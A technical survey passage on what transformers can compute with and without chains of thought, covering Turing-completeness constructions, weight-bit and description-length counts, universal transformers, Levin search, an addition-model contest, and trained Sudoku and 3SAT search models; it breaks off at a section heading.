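Extra weights can reduce the number of written steps in this design. Li and Wang represent each tape as two stacks, one for the cells on each side of the head, and each stack as a series of queues, each larger than the last by a constant factor. The top of the stack is in the smallest queue, where the machine can reach it quickly. The machine moves a batch of symbols to or from the next queue only when the smallest one fills up or runs empty, and it uses the largest queues very rarely.

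Simulating one step of a machine with k tapes takes about s^(6k/K) tokens, where K is the total number of heads across all layers. With two tapes, this is s for K = 12 and s^0.1 for K = 120. For a memory of s = 1,000 cells, s^0.1 is about 2, so ten times as many heads make the chain about 500 times shorter, ignoring constant factors. The heads attend only to tokens at a few fixed distances, so each new token takes a fixed amount of computation however long the window is.

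### Fixed models and growing families

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these theorems do not establish the claims in their papers' titles. A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of at most N tokens. A type of system is Turing-complete only if, for every algorithm, it includes a single system that runs that algorithm on inputs of any length. A proof that lets the window or the precision grow with the run describes a family of models, with a different one for each length, much like a family of circuits. Cui and colleagues therefore classify the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues as results about families, along with the queue construction, because its window grows with s. They accept that such theorems are meaningful as bounds on the resources a computation needs.

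What a fixed model can compute then depends on the software that selects which tokens go into its window. If this software can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete no matter what the model does, so Cui and colleagues consider only very simple software. In one case, the model must summarise earlier text whenever the window is full, and the summary must fit into the same N tokens. The system can then recognise only regular languages, because the window has finitely many possible contents and behaves like the state of a finite automaton. It cannot, for example, check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. This is consistent with the theorems about summaries by Yang and colleagues and by Brösamle and Eckstein, because those theorems allow summaries as long as the tape.

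In the other case, the software keeps a queue of any length outside the model. It shows the model the tokens at the front, adds the model's output at the rear and removes the first token. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer with a window of two tokens can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. They build on work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues, who showed that such a system can run any algorithm if it can add up to two tokens per step.

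This last result also suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that the network's weights stay fixed and only the store of text gets longer. A Turing machine likewise needs more tape for a longer computation but remains the same machine. A laptop is also a finite automaton by the strict standard, since its memory is finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens could have up to 10^5,000,000 different windows, so the limits of finite automata have little bearing on the problems it meets in practice.

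The objection is strongest against Li and colleagues' circuit simulation, whose weights change with the length of the input and contain more and more of the computation as it grows. Brösamle and Eckstein's network also grows, but only with the logarithm of the run's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation needs a growing window and growing precision, so no real model could carry it out for runs of every length. But the rule table in its weights stays the same size, and the count of weight bits does not depend on whether the result is called Turing-complete.

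### Two ways to multiply shuffles

As an example of these counts, consider computing the product of a list of shuffles of five cups, where the list contains only two kinds of shuffle. One swaps the first two cups, and the other moves the last cup to the front and every other cup one place along. Together these two generate S5, meaning that sequences of them produce all 120 shuffles.

A model with a chain of thought can write down the running product after each shuffle. At every step it needs the same rule table, which gives the new product for each combination of current product and next shuffle. There are 120 possible products and two possible shuffles, so the table has 240 entries. Each entry needs seven bits to identify one of the 120 products, so the whole table takes 1,680 bits.

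A model without a chain of thought can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, as a circuit of logarithmic depth does. Brösamle and Eckstein give a construction of this type for every finite automaton, with one attention head per layer and weights of −1, 0 and 1. In the simplest case each round takes one layer, and ten layers reduce 1,024 shuffles to one. After the first few layers, a layer may have to combine any two of the 120 possible shuffles, so a full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries of 7 bits each, or 100,800 bits. If each of the ten layers has its own copy, the total is about a million bits.

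The tree therefore stores 600 times as much as the chain. Its table is 60 times as large, because it has to multiply by all 120 shuffles instead of two, and the tree stores that table ten times.

The weights of an actual network would take somewhat more space. Suppose each shuffle is coded as seven digits, each −1 or 1, and the two generators are coded as −1 and 1. The feedforward block can use one hidden unit for each entry in the rule table. Each unit reads eight digits and has a weight of −1 or 1 for each, chosen so that a complete match gives a sum of 8 and any mismatch gives at most 6. The unit computes ReLU(sum − 7), which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and its seven output weights write the code of the new product. With 15 weights per unit, the 240 units need 3,600 one-bit weights. In the tree, each unit reads 14 digits and writes seven, so ten layers need about three million one-bit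 weights. Neither figure includes the attention that finds the right shuffles or the constant −7 in each unit.

All these numbers are for naive tables, and much smaller networks may exist. The bottom layer of the tree has only 2 × 2 = 4 possible pairs, so its table needs only four entries. The next layer needs at most 16 entries and the one after that at most 256. These smaller tables reduce the total from about a million bits to about 710,000. A network could also represent an arrangement as five separate cup positions and calculate each product without a full table. No one has shown that either method needs anything close to the numbers above.

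The gap widens for longer lists. A million shuffles need 20 layers, which take about two million bits if each layer has its own table. The chain is now a million entries long, but it still needs a table of 1,680 bits.

### Many copies with a short description

The ten tables in the tree are identical, so a program that generates the network's weights can contain the table once, followed by an instruction to copy it into all ten layers. The nine extra copies take up 90% of the million bits but add almost nothing to the description length.

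The table has a short description as well. If lists a and b give the positions to which two shuffles move the cups, the Python expression `tuple(a[i]for i in b)` computes the product of the shuffles. The expression is 21 characters, or 168 bits, and replaces all 14,400 entries. It also replaces the 240 entries of the smaller table if the program has the two generators, which take seven bits each.

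| What is counted | Chain of thought | Ten-layer tree |
|---|---|---|
| Every table in full | 1,680 bits | 1,008,000 bits |
| Each different table once | 1,680 bits | 100,800 bits |
| A rule that generates the table | 168 bits, plus 14 for the generators | 168 bits, plus a few for the number of layers |

The last row leaves out the program that turns the rule's table into weights and connects the layers. That program would differ somewhat between the two networks, but it would not need to grow with the list. The chain therefore has a 600-to-one advantage by raw count, but the two networks are nearly equal in description length.

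The same argument applies to any algorithm that repeats a fixed rule. Suppose a network performs t steps in t successive layers, with a copy of the rule in each. Then, up to an additive constant,

description length of the network ≤ description length of the rule + O(log t),

because a program only needs the rule and the number of copies. For a million layers, the number of copies takes 20 bits. Letting the network write out its steps could therefore save nearly all of its parameters while shortening its description by only a few dozen bits.

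Brösamle and Eckstein's software for turning Turing machines into transformers generates the weights from only the rule table and r, the number of digits in each position code. The description length of the weights is therefore at most the length of this software plus the rule table and a few bits for r, and it barely increases as the number of parameters, (log t)³, grows. The position encodings of Li and colleagues are also highly compressible when the circuit comes from a small Turing machine, even though they contain more numbers than the machine has steps. If the circuit has no pattern, their description length is close to their raw size.

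The argument depends on repetition. If a network's ten layers contained ten unrelated tables, its description would have to include all ten. The model could use a chain of thought to apply them in ten written steps, but this would not help much because its weights would still have to contain every table.

The relevant count depends on how the network is produced. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has separate weights, so training has to find the table separately in every layer that uses it. A measure of simplicity based on description length counts the table only once.

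### Looped layers

Weight sharing can also be part of the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and each run starts from the previous run's output vectors. The shared weights therefore count only once. A looped version of the tree needs one table of 100,800 bits for any number of shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers of logarithmic depth work this way, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein's have different weights in every layer.

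A loop could even use the small table with 240 entries. It would multiply in one shuffle per round, so 1,024 shuffles would take 1,024 rounds, with no intermediate tokens written. The saving in weights comes from reusing the same rule, which a loop does just as a chain of thought does. The two differ in where they keep their results. Each written step passes on a single token and adds a position to the text, so the available memory grows as the model writes. A loop passes on all the vectors in full but has only the positions it started with. Cui and colleagues point out that looped models repeatedly modify a fixed-length input, so they still need a larger window for a longer input.

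## Universal transformers and algorithms given in the prompt

A transformer's weights can encode the rule table of a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. Alan Turing described the first such machine in 1936. A transformer that simulates a universal machine can run a new algorithm without changing its weights, because the prompt supplies both the program and its input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* concludes from its construction that one transformer with a fixed number of weight bits can compute every computable function, as long as the prompt describes a suitable machine.

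### A programming language with 23 tokens

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, built such a transformer explicitly. They designed a machine whose programs are easy to write in a prompt, because applying the construction by Pérez and colleagues to a known universal machine would have produced a cumbersome network. Their machine has two tapes, A and B, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, and it follows a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction moves one of the heads by one cell, writes a digit, halts the machine, or jumps to another instruction if the cell under one of the heads has a certain value.

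Most instructions are single tokens. AR, for example, moves the head on tape A to the right. Jumps need several tokens because a program can have any length while the vocabulary has only 23 tokens. The prompt therefore gives the distance of a jump as a row of plus or minus signs, closed by @. This program moves right along tape A until it finds a 0:

`AR A? - @ #`

The middle part means "if the cell on tape A contains 1, go back one instruction", and # means "halt". The full prompt also has a marker at each end.

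The input follows the program, disguised as a record of steps that the machine has already taken. Each input digit fills two cells, 10 for a 0 and 11 for a 1, so that 00 can stand for a blank. If the input is a single 1, the record moves the head two cells right, then twice moves it left and writes a 1, and finally jumps back six instructions to the start of the program. This takes 14 tokens. The transformer then writes the following:

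| Instruction | What happens on tape A | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| AR | The head moves to cell 1 | AR |
| A? - @ | The cell contains 1, so the machine jumps back | = - @ |
| AR | The head moves to cell 2 | AR |
| A? - @ | The cell contains 0, so the machine goes on | / |
| # | The machine halts with 11 on the tape | A colon, the answer 1 and an end marker |

The network finds the number of the next instruction by adding up the record, using attention and layer normalisation as in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation. Completed moves and writes, failed jumps and plus signs each count as +1, and minus signs count as −1. The input record above adds up to 6 − 6 = 0, the number of the first instruction. The network then fetches the instruction with that number from the prompt and looks up the latest digits written to the cells under the two heads.

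Qiu and colleagues list 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3 as the only parameter values in their network. The construction also subtracts, so there are up to nine values once signs are included, and four bits are enough to store each parameter. The number of parameters is fixed, although Qiu and colleagues do not calculate it.

Simulating t steps of a two-tape Turing machine takes O(t) written steps, and simulating a machine with more tapes takes O(t log t). These bounds hide a large constant. The translation turns each state of a two-tape machine into 27 instructions, and a change of state can mean a jump across much of the program. For a machine with 100 states and random transitions, the average jump would need about 900 signs, and each machine step would take about 900 written tokens. The prompt would have more than 700,000 tokens, although the machine's rule table takes only about 4,700 bits.

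### A universal machine run by Gemini

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested whether an existing language model could run a universal machine. They used a Lag system, a type of string-rewriting system that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols that rule gives to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A simple loop gave the model the next two symbols, the model supplied the result of the rule, and the loop added that result to the string.

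Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each of the 262 symbols combines a tape symbol with information about the machine's state and head movement. They put copies of the entire rule list into Gemini 1.5 Pro's system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every query. They then gave the model the left-hand side of each rule and compared its answer with the right-hand side. After some experimentation, they found a single prompt with which the model got every rule right.

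This finite check covers runs of any length because the model's input is always the system prompt and two symbols. The check requires the model to always give the same output for the same input, so Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero and fixed the random seeds.

A long run would be extremely slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated head one cell left takes 2n queries, while moving it one cell right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. Moving right takes longer because a rule rewrites a symbol based on the symbol to its right, so information can pass left quickly but has to circle the string many times to move one place right. With 100 symbols, a move left takes 200 queries and a move right takes 980,400. If the model made one error per million queries, a single move right would contain an error more than half the time.

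Cui and colleagues accept this as a result about one fixed system, but they count the transformer by Qiu and colleagues among the growing families of models. The experiment barely tests Gemini's ability to reason, however, since each query only requires it to find a pair of symbols in a list. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that, for any Turing machine, a lookup table for sequences of four symbols can replace the model, so universality requires only a small set of rules applied without error and a memory that can grow.

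The rule list also uses many more bits than the information in it requires. Each rule names at least three symbols of about eight bits each, so the 2,027 rules take about 49,000 bits. All the rules follow from a Turing machine table with 15 × 2 = 30 entries. Each entry is one of 2 × 2 × 15 = 60 possible instructions, so the table takes 30 × log₂ 60, or about 177 bits.

### How small a universal machine can be

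Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal Turing machine could be. Marvin Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols in 1962, and Yurii Rogozhin later found one with four states and six symbols. Rogozhin's rule table has 4 × 6 = 24 entries, each with 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible instructions, so it takes

24 × log₂ 48 ≈ 134 bits,

about as much as 17 characters of plain text. The next table compares three machines. The running times come from a survey by Neary and Woods (2011), *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, and are for simulating t steps of an ordinary one-tape machine.

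| States | Symbols | Found by | Rule table | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Minsky | 163 bits | O(t⁴ (log t)²) |
| 4 | 6 | Rogozhin | 134 bits | O(t⁴ (log t)²) |
| 15 | 2 | Neary and Woods | 177 bits | O(t⁶) |

The 134 bits do not include the transformer that applies the table. If a feedforward block stores the table in the same way as the one for the shuffles, each of the 24 hidden units reads five digits and writes six, so the table takes 24 × 11 = 264 one-bit weights. The attention weights are additional.

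The figure also excludes the program. Rogozhin's machine simulates a 2-tag system, which reads the first symbol of a string, appends a fixed sequence for that symbol and deletes the first two symbols. The machine cannot read an ordinary rule table, so the user has to translate the program into a tag system and write that system on the tape.

A Turing machine's table can be smaller if some of its bits are stored on the tape instead. If the tape may contain a repeating pattern instead of blanks, a machine with two states and four symbols is universal, and its table takes only 8 × log₂ 16 = 32 bits. Woods and Neary (2006), in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, explain that earlier machines of this kind, by Matthew Cook, are so small because the repeating pattern contains a program.

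Small universal machines also take many more steps than the programs they simulate. For about forty years, the smallest ones seemed to need exponentially many, because the standard tag system stored the tape's contents as a number in unary, with one symbol for each unit. Woods and Neary found a translation that needs only polynomially many. Even so, their bound for a program that takes t steps grows as t⁴ (log t)², which is about 100 trillion when t is 1,000. A transformer with the program's own rule table in its weights could run the same program in about 1,000 written steps.

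### The same bound for every algorithm

Let c be the number of weight bits in a universal transformer. For every algorithm, there is a prompt that makes this transformer run it, so

weight bits needed ≤ c.

The bound is the same for adding two numbers as for following a tax code of 10,000 pages, so we cannot use it to tell which algorithm needs fewer weight bits. The two algorithms differ in the length of the program p, which the bound does not include. If the prompt does not contain p, the weights can store it, for instance as fixed text that the network prepends to every input. The total is then about c + |p| bits, where |p| is the length of p in bits, and the ranking of algorithms again depends on |p|.

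A trained language model can get part of an algorithm from its weights and the rest from the prompt. A request for long division can be very short if the model has already learned the method. Gemini's prompt had to contain all 2,027 rules because the model could not have learned in training which symbols stood for what. The prompt therefore has to supply as many bits as the algorithm's description length given the weights, which can be far below its description length on its own.

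If an algorithm is in neither the weights nor the prompt, the model can still find it by trying programs until one works.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to search through all programs without wasting too much time on bad ones. The method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof or a route through a maze. In phase i, the search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits, and checks any answer it produces. In each phase, a program therefore gets half as much time as one that is a bit shorter.

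The programs come from a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. If program p finds and checks a solution in t steps, it gets enough time once 2^(i − |p|) is at least t. Adding up all the phases until then gives

total time ≤ 4 · 2^|p| · t,

apart from the overhead of switching between programs.

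Because the factor 4 · 2^|p| does not depend on the input, Levin's search is as fast as the best algorithm for the problem, up to a constant factor, even if nobody knows that algorithm. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* notes that a transformer could simulate this search and would then need no program for the particular problem in its prompt or weights. The paper takes this as a sign that a fixed transformer can in principle achieve a form of general reasoning.

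The constant makes this useless for all but the shortest programs:

| Length of the program | Factor by which the search is slower |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 4,000 |
| 30 bits | About 4 billion |
| 44 bits, like the table of the five-state machine | About 70 trillion |
| 100 bits | About 5 × 10³⁰ |

Each bit that the weights or the prompt supplies halves the search time. When searching for a program that runs for 1,000 steps, a model that can write a billion tokens could make up for about 18 missing bits. Practical searches do much better because they start from good guesses, but those guesses also require information, which usually comes from training. Even Levin's search needs a test for solutions, which the weights or the prompt must contain.

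Levin's search also shows that description length does not account for running time. The search program is short, so "find a proof of this statement" has a short description even if every fast method for finding proofs is long. Levin proposed a measure that also counts time, the minimum of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that produce the result in time t. By this measure, a program that is 20 bits longer is worth storing if it runs more than about a million times faster.

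### Changing the language

The length |p| depends on the language of the programs, though only up to a constant. The invariance theorem states this exactly. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x on the universal machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

Here c is the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U. It is the same for every x, so it hardly matters for objects whose shortest programs are millions of bits long.

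For short programs, the constant can change which of two algorithms is simpler. For any language and any algorithm, we can define a new language in which the program "0" runs the chosen algorithm and "1" followed by an old program runs that program. The chosen algorithm now takes one bit, and everything else gets one bit longer. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the new language has to contain the chosen algorithm. A claim that one algorithm is 50 bits simpler than another therefore means little without a reason to prefer a particular language.

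For a neural network, the architecture and the way of encoding its weights take the place of the language.

### Codes for transformer weights

Shaw and colleagues looked for encodings of transformer weights that come close to the shortest possible description. They start from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of a set of data is the one that minimises

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model.

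The second part is the usual training loss, which is small if the model predicts the data well. The first part depends on a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Weights with probability q under the prior take −log₂ q bits.

Shaw and colleagues prove that there are priors for which this total approaches the best that any computable encoding can achieve, up to an additive constant, as the networks get larger. Their proof uses a universal machine in which a row of trainable vectors in front of the input contains a program z, and the other weights form an interpreter that runs it. Under the prior, the program takes |z| bits to encode and the interpreter takes a fixed number. The network in the proof performs its steps in successive layers, but they suggest that it could write the steps out instead.

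They also examine simpler encodings, closer to existing ways of compressing networks. Suppose the network has room for a program of up to s symbols and runs for up to t steps. The table shows how the upper limit on the description length grows as they remove one feature after another.

| Encoding | Bits, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Weights restricted to a few values, program space cut to the length needed, all layers share weights | \|z\| + log s |
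| Without restricting the weights to a few values | O(\|z\|) + log s |
| Also without cutting the program space | O(s) |
| Also with separate weights in every layer | O(s) + O(t) |

In the last row, the network needs weight bits for every step it might take, as the tree for multiplying shuffles did when each layer had its own table. The number of weight bits also depends on where the program is stored. If it is in the feedforward weights instead of the vectors in front of the input, the construction's limit on weight bits grows with |z|², because the matrices have to get both wider and taller. A 1,000-bit program could then take on the order of a million weight bits.

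These results describe the best weights under each encoding, but training may not find them. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, using a training objective that rewards short descriptions. Each weight has a range of values instead of a single value, and a wide range takes few bits to describe because the exact value doesn't matter. The prior is a mixture of bell curves, so the objective favours weights that cluster around a few values.

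One network started training from random weights and another from a hand-constructed solution. A third used the ordinary objective, which has no penalty for complexity. All three answered every training example correctly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
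| Constructed by hand | Short description | 870 | 100% |

The hand-constructed solution scores clearly better on the objective. It takes about 3,200 times fewer bits and also works on longer inputs. Gradient descent from random weights did not come close to it. Even 870 bits is well above the 112 bits of the Python expression `x.count("1")%2`, although the 112 bits exclude the Python interpreter.

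To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Random starting weights again led to a poor solution, in which the bell curves in the prior had merged into a single broad one. The good solution needs several narrow curves, so that each weight can take one of a few exact values and be encoded in few bits. They suspect that this collapse is one cause of the failure and suggest trying optimisation methods that prevent it, or different encodings. Parity is also unusually hard for gradient descent to learn, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

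## What small trained models learn

Addition is better than parity for comparing hand-built and trained weights, because more than twenty people have competed to build models that add with as few parameters as possible. Experiments on Sudoku and logical formulas measure what models learn from training when they have to write out a long search.

### A contest in ten-digit addition

In 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the problem into an open contest called AdderBoard.

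An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. It must have at least one self-attention layer and generate the sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input before the next is generated. The program around the network must be a generation loop that would work for any transformer, so it cannot line up digits or keep track of carries. Contestants may choose the input format, such as reversed digits, as long as it does not give away the answer.

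A number that the network uses in several places counts as one parameter. Position encodings count only if the network learns them. Separate leaderboards rank networks with hand-set weights and networks trained by a general-purpose method.

| Entry | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first model | Trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first model | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
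| Smallest trained entry, April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-set entry, April 2026 | Set by hand | 10 | 100% |

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes an even smaller trained model, with 57 parameters. (Arseniy Zarechnev lists Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a co-author.) The April leaderboard does not include this model, and Zarechnev's best entry there has 67 parameters.

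In early results, several contestants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but later entries shared weights in new ways and needed less than a tenth as many.

Random additions rarely test long carries. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that failed whenever a carry passed through three or more columns in a row would still be right about 99.7% of the time. The contest's checking program therefore adds ten special cases, including the longest possible carries. The 57-parameter model got all 10,010 cases right.

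### Two ways to add

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a two-layer entry with 36 hand-set parameters. The model adds without representing carries, by keeping the whole sum in a single number and reading off the digits one by one.

The network first needs the place value of each digit. It gets this from ALiBi, a position method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. If the score falls by log 10 for each token of distance, the attention weight falls by a factor of ten, since e^(−log 10) = 1/10. A head that attends to the marker in front of a number therefore returns descending powers of ten along its digits. The plus sign and the equals sign restart the sequence.

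Ordinary softmax would cancel out the common decay because it rescales the weights to add up to 1. The network uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator, which preserves the decay.

The network multiplies each digit by its place value and averages the products over the text, counting the answer's digits as negative. Apart from a known factor, this average is the part of the sum not yet written. For 47 + 85, this remainder starts at 132, or 1.32 hundreds. The network compares 1.32 with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, one value for each possible digit. The nearest is 1.5, so it writes 1. The remainder is now 32, or 3.2 tens, which is nearest to 3.5, so it writes 3. That leaves 2, which lies exactly between 1.5 and 2.5, so the network needs a small correction for the last digit.

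The sum of two ten-digit numbers can have 11 digits, and 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, so the network calculates with 64-bit numbers. Its author doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large scores would make training unstable.

The trained network of Zarechnev and Claude adds two numbers column by column, starting with the ones column. Digits in the same column of the two inputs and the answer share a position code, and attention uses only these codes, so it can find both input digits of a column wherever they are in the text. The network represents the digits 0 to 9 as points on an arc, about 7.7 degrees apart. If attention gives two digits equal weight, their average points in a direction that depends only on their sum. A feedforward block with two hidden units then detects carries. With a single hidden unit, the network did not learn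 the task.

Because the answer starts with the units digit, the inputs and the digits written so far determine the carry into the next column. A column produces a carry exactly when its two input digits add up to more than the digit written below them. For example, 7 + 5 = 12, which is more than the 2 written below, or the 3 if there was an incoming carry. The digits of the answer can therefore serve as a chain of thought. Zarechnev and Claude are inconsistent about whether their network uses them this way. They first describe a circuit that computes carries directly from the inputs, but later write that the 57-parameter model passes carries through its output.

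Whether training succeeded depended heavily on the order and mix of examples. Training began with short numbers and many long carries, and the share of long carries then fell on a fixed schedule. All three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded with this schedule, while only about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter version succeeded with an earlier one. The two versions are almost the same size, so the difference was in how easily they learned the task rather than in what they could compute.

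### What the parameter count leaves out

At 32 bits each, 57 parameters take 1,824 weight bits, and 10 parameters take 320. A full table for one column of addition has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, counting the incoming carry. Each entry has 20 possible results, so the table takes 200 × log₂ 20, or about 864 bits. By this count, the best trained network, at 1,824 bits, is about twice the size of the table, while Claude Code's first model had nearly 200,000 weight bits.

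These figures leave out much of what the networks contain. The hand-set entry's 36 parameters take up 2,304 bits, at 64 bits each. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the same design has 95 parameters if every non-zero matrix entry is counted. The count could drop to about 12 with further reuse of weights, a mixture of position methods and free embeddings. None of these totals includes the ALiBi slope of log 10, which builds base ten into the network.

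Zarechnev and Claude likewise do not count the four fixed numbers that define their position codes, which place ten columns of digits along one turn of a spiral. They reached their design through twelve rounds of changes, testing each one, and the final version uses one 2 × 5 matrix for three different purposes. Such choices build knowledge about addition into the architecture, which the parameter count does not measure. A general-purpose language model has to learn that knowledge in its weights.

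These numbers are also only a provisional measure of how many more parameters a trained network needs than a hand-set one. Zarechnev and Claude compared their trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 of hand-set networks and got a factor of 1.43. The later hand-set record of 10 parameters raises that factor to 5.7.

### Sudoku by written search

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers on much longer computations. They solved about four million difficult Sudoku puzzles with a conventional depth-first search. At every step, the search picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, lists those digits and tries the smallest. If a cell has no possible digits left, the search returns to the most recent cell that still has an untried digit.

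The models learned to write out this search, with each line giving a cell and its remaining digits. One group kept the whole record in the text. The other wrote a summary about every 512 tokens, containing the puzzle and the choices on the current path, and continued from that summary alone.

| Layers | Parameters | Summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.0 million | Yes | Solved the puzzles reliably, and extra layers helped little |
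| 6 | 19.0 million | No | Often failed on long searches, even within the training length of 16,384 tokens |
| 6, with 32-bit instead of 16-bit activations | 19.0 million | No | Failed in the same way |
| 8 | 25.3 million | No | Nearly perfect up to 16,384 tokens |
| 12, with longer vectors | 85.2 million | Yes | 99.96% on random test puzzles |

The comparison tests two theories of what long chains require. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation needs higher precision for longer texts, but higher precision did not help here. Brösamle and Eckstein's ternary construction needs a larger network instead, and adding two layers did help. The evidence is limited because training the six-layer model for two and a half times as long improved its accuracy on shorter searches, and the researchers acknowledge that six layers might succeed in longer runs with other settings.

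The largest model learned only from puzzles whose full search took at most 4,096 tokens, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each. If every wrong token spoiled the answer, this success rate would mean fewer than one error in ten million tokens. Some errors may be harmless, so the true error rate could be higher.

The theorem gives a very loose upper bound on the layers needed. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the construction uses 43 layers with hard attention and 86 with softmax and rounding, while the trained model used eight. The trained model runs a different algorithm from the construction, which simulates a Turing machine one step at a time. With GPT-3's 96 layers, the softmax version of the proof guarantees runs of only about 8,000 steps.

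The trained models are much larger than the algorithm. At 16 bits per parameter, the six-layer model has about 300 million weight bits, while a program for the same search fits in 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. But Brösamle and Eckstein were not looking for the smallest possible network. They chose the model size by varying only the number of layers, and their smallest model still had 12.7 million parameters.

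### Logical search in seven layers

Written search can also use parallel work within each pass. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that solves 3SAT by trial and error. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains up to three statements, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false", and requires at least one of them to hold. The transformer guesses the value of a variable and writes down what follows. If it finds a contradiction, it writes a backtrack token and revises its latest guess.

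Each pass checks all the clauses at once. For p variables there are 2p possible statements, and the network represents each clause as a vector with a 1 for each statement in the clause. A second vector has a 1 for each statement that the current values have not ruled out. The dot product of the two is the number of statements in the clause that can still be true. If it is 0, the current values contradict the formula. If it is 1, the remaining statement must be true.

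In the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₄ is false", only the third statement is still possible once the transformer has made x₁ false and x₂ true, so the dot product is 1 and x₄ must be false. Attention can pick out the clauses with the lowest dot products, so the number of clauses does not affect the longest possible chain.

The network has seven layers with five heads each, and its parameter count grows as p², where p is the number of variables. Each parameter needs up to about p bits, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses, so the total number of weight bits grows roughly as p³. The chain has at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens. This limit more than doubles with each added variable and is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables.

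Pan and colleagues also wrote a tool that turns ordinary array code into transformer weights, and used it to build this network for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. The network correctly decided all 102,000 test formulas. For p variables, its chains were never longer than 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 tokens when p is 20. The weights depend on formula size because softmax must concentrate more sharply as the number of variables grows.

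Models with 70 million and 160 million parameters were trained on 500,000 formulas with complete chains. On new formulas with the same numbers of variables as in training, the models were right at least 99% of the time about whether a solution existed. This held even for pairs of formulas that differed in a single token but had opposite answers, so the models could not have been guessing from simple statistics. Between 86% and 99% of the chains they generated had no invalid step.

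Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than the models had seen. Pan and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theorem, in which the network has to grow with the number of variables, p. But the trained models probably didn't lack parameters, since they had tens of millions and p² is only 400 for 20 variables. The models had probably learned a procedure that depended on the size of the training formulas.

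The Sudoku task required an easier kind of generalisation, because the models had to apply a familiar step more times rather than to a larger problem. The hardest searches were at least 250 times longer than those in training, but the grid always had 81 cells and the summaries stayed about the same size.

### Learning from complete chains

The Sudoku and 3SAT models learned from chains that a conventional program had written. A complete 1,000-token chain, for example, provides 1,000 prediction examples, each pairing the text so far with the correct next token. Training can therefore correct each step separately, without tracing a wrong answer back to the step that caused it.

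Magen and colleagues prove that this makes learning efficient for their single neuron. Take the version with the threshold function, and let z be the text so far, w the weights and b a constant. Each token then gives one condition on the weights:

- w · z + b ≥ 0 if the next token is 1
- w · z + b < 0 if the next token is 0.

Linear programming can find, in polynomial time, weights that meet all these conditions. If trained on enough chains, the neuron will probably also give the right final answer on most new inputs. The guarantee covers every computation a Turing machine can do in polynomial time, provided the chains record the neuron's own steps for that computation.

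Eran Malach argued in 2023 that much of the power of language models comes from their chains of thought rather than from a particular architecture. As Magen and colleagues point out, his proof allowed a different predictor at every step. In 2025, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues analysed the more realistic case where one predictor handles all steps. Sharing one predictor also helps learning. Later work showed that the number of training chains needed does not have to grow with their length.

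Magen and colleagues recorded the internal values of an image classifier and trained a single neuron to reproduce them in sequence. After training on 4,000 recordings, the neuron agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of test images, although it had no access to the classifier's weights. The recordings included the result of every intermediate operation. Explanations written by people leave out many steps, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

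### Learning from answers alone

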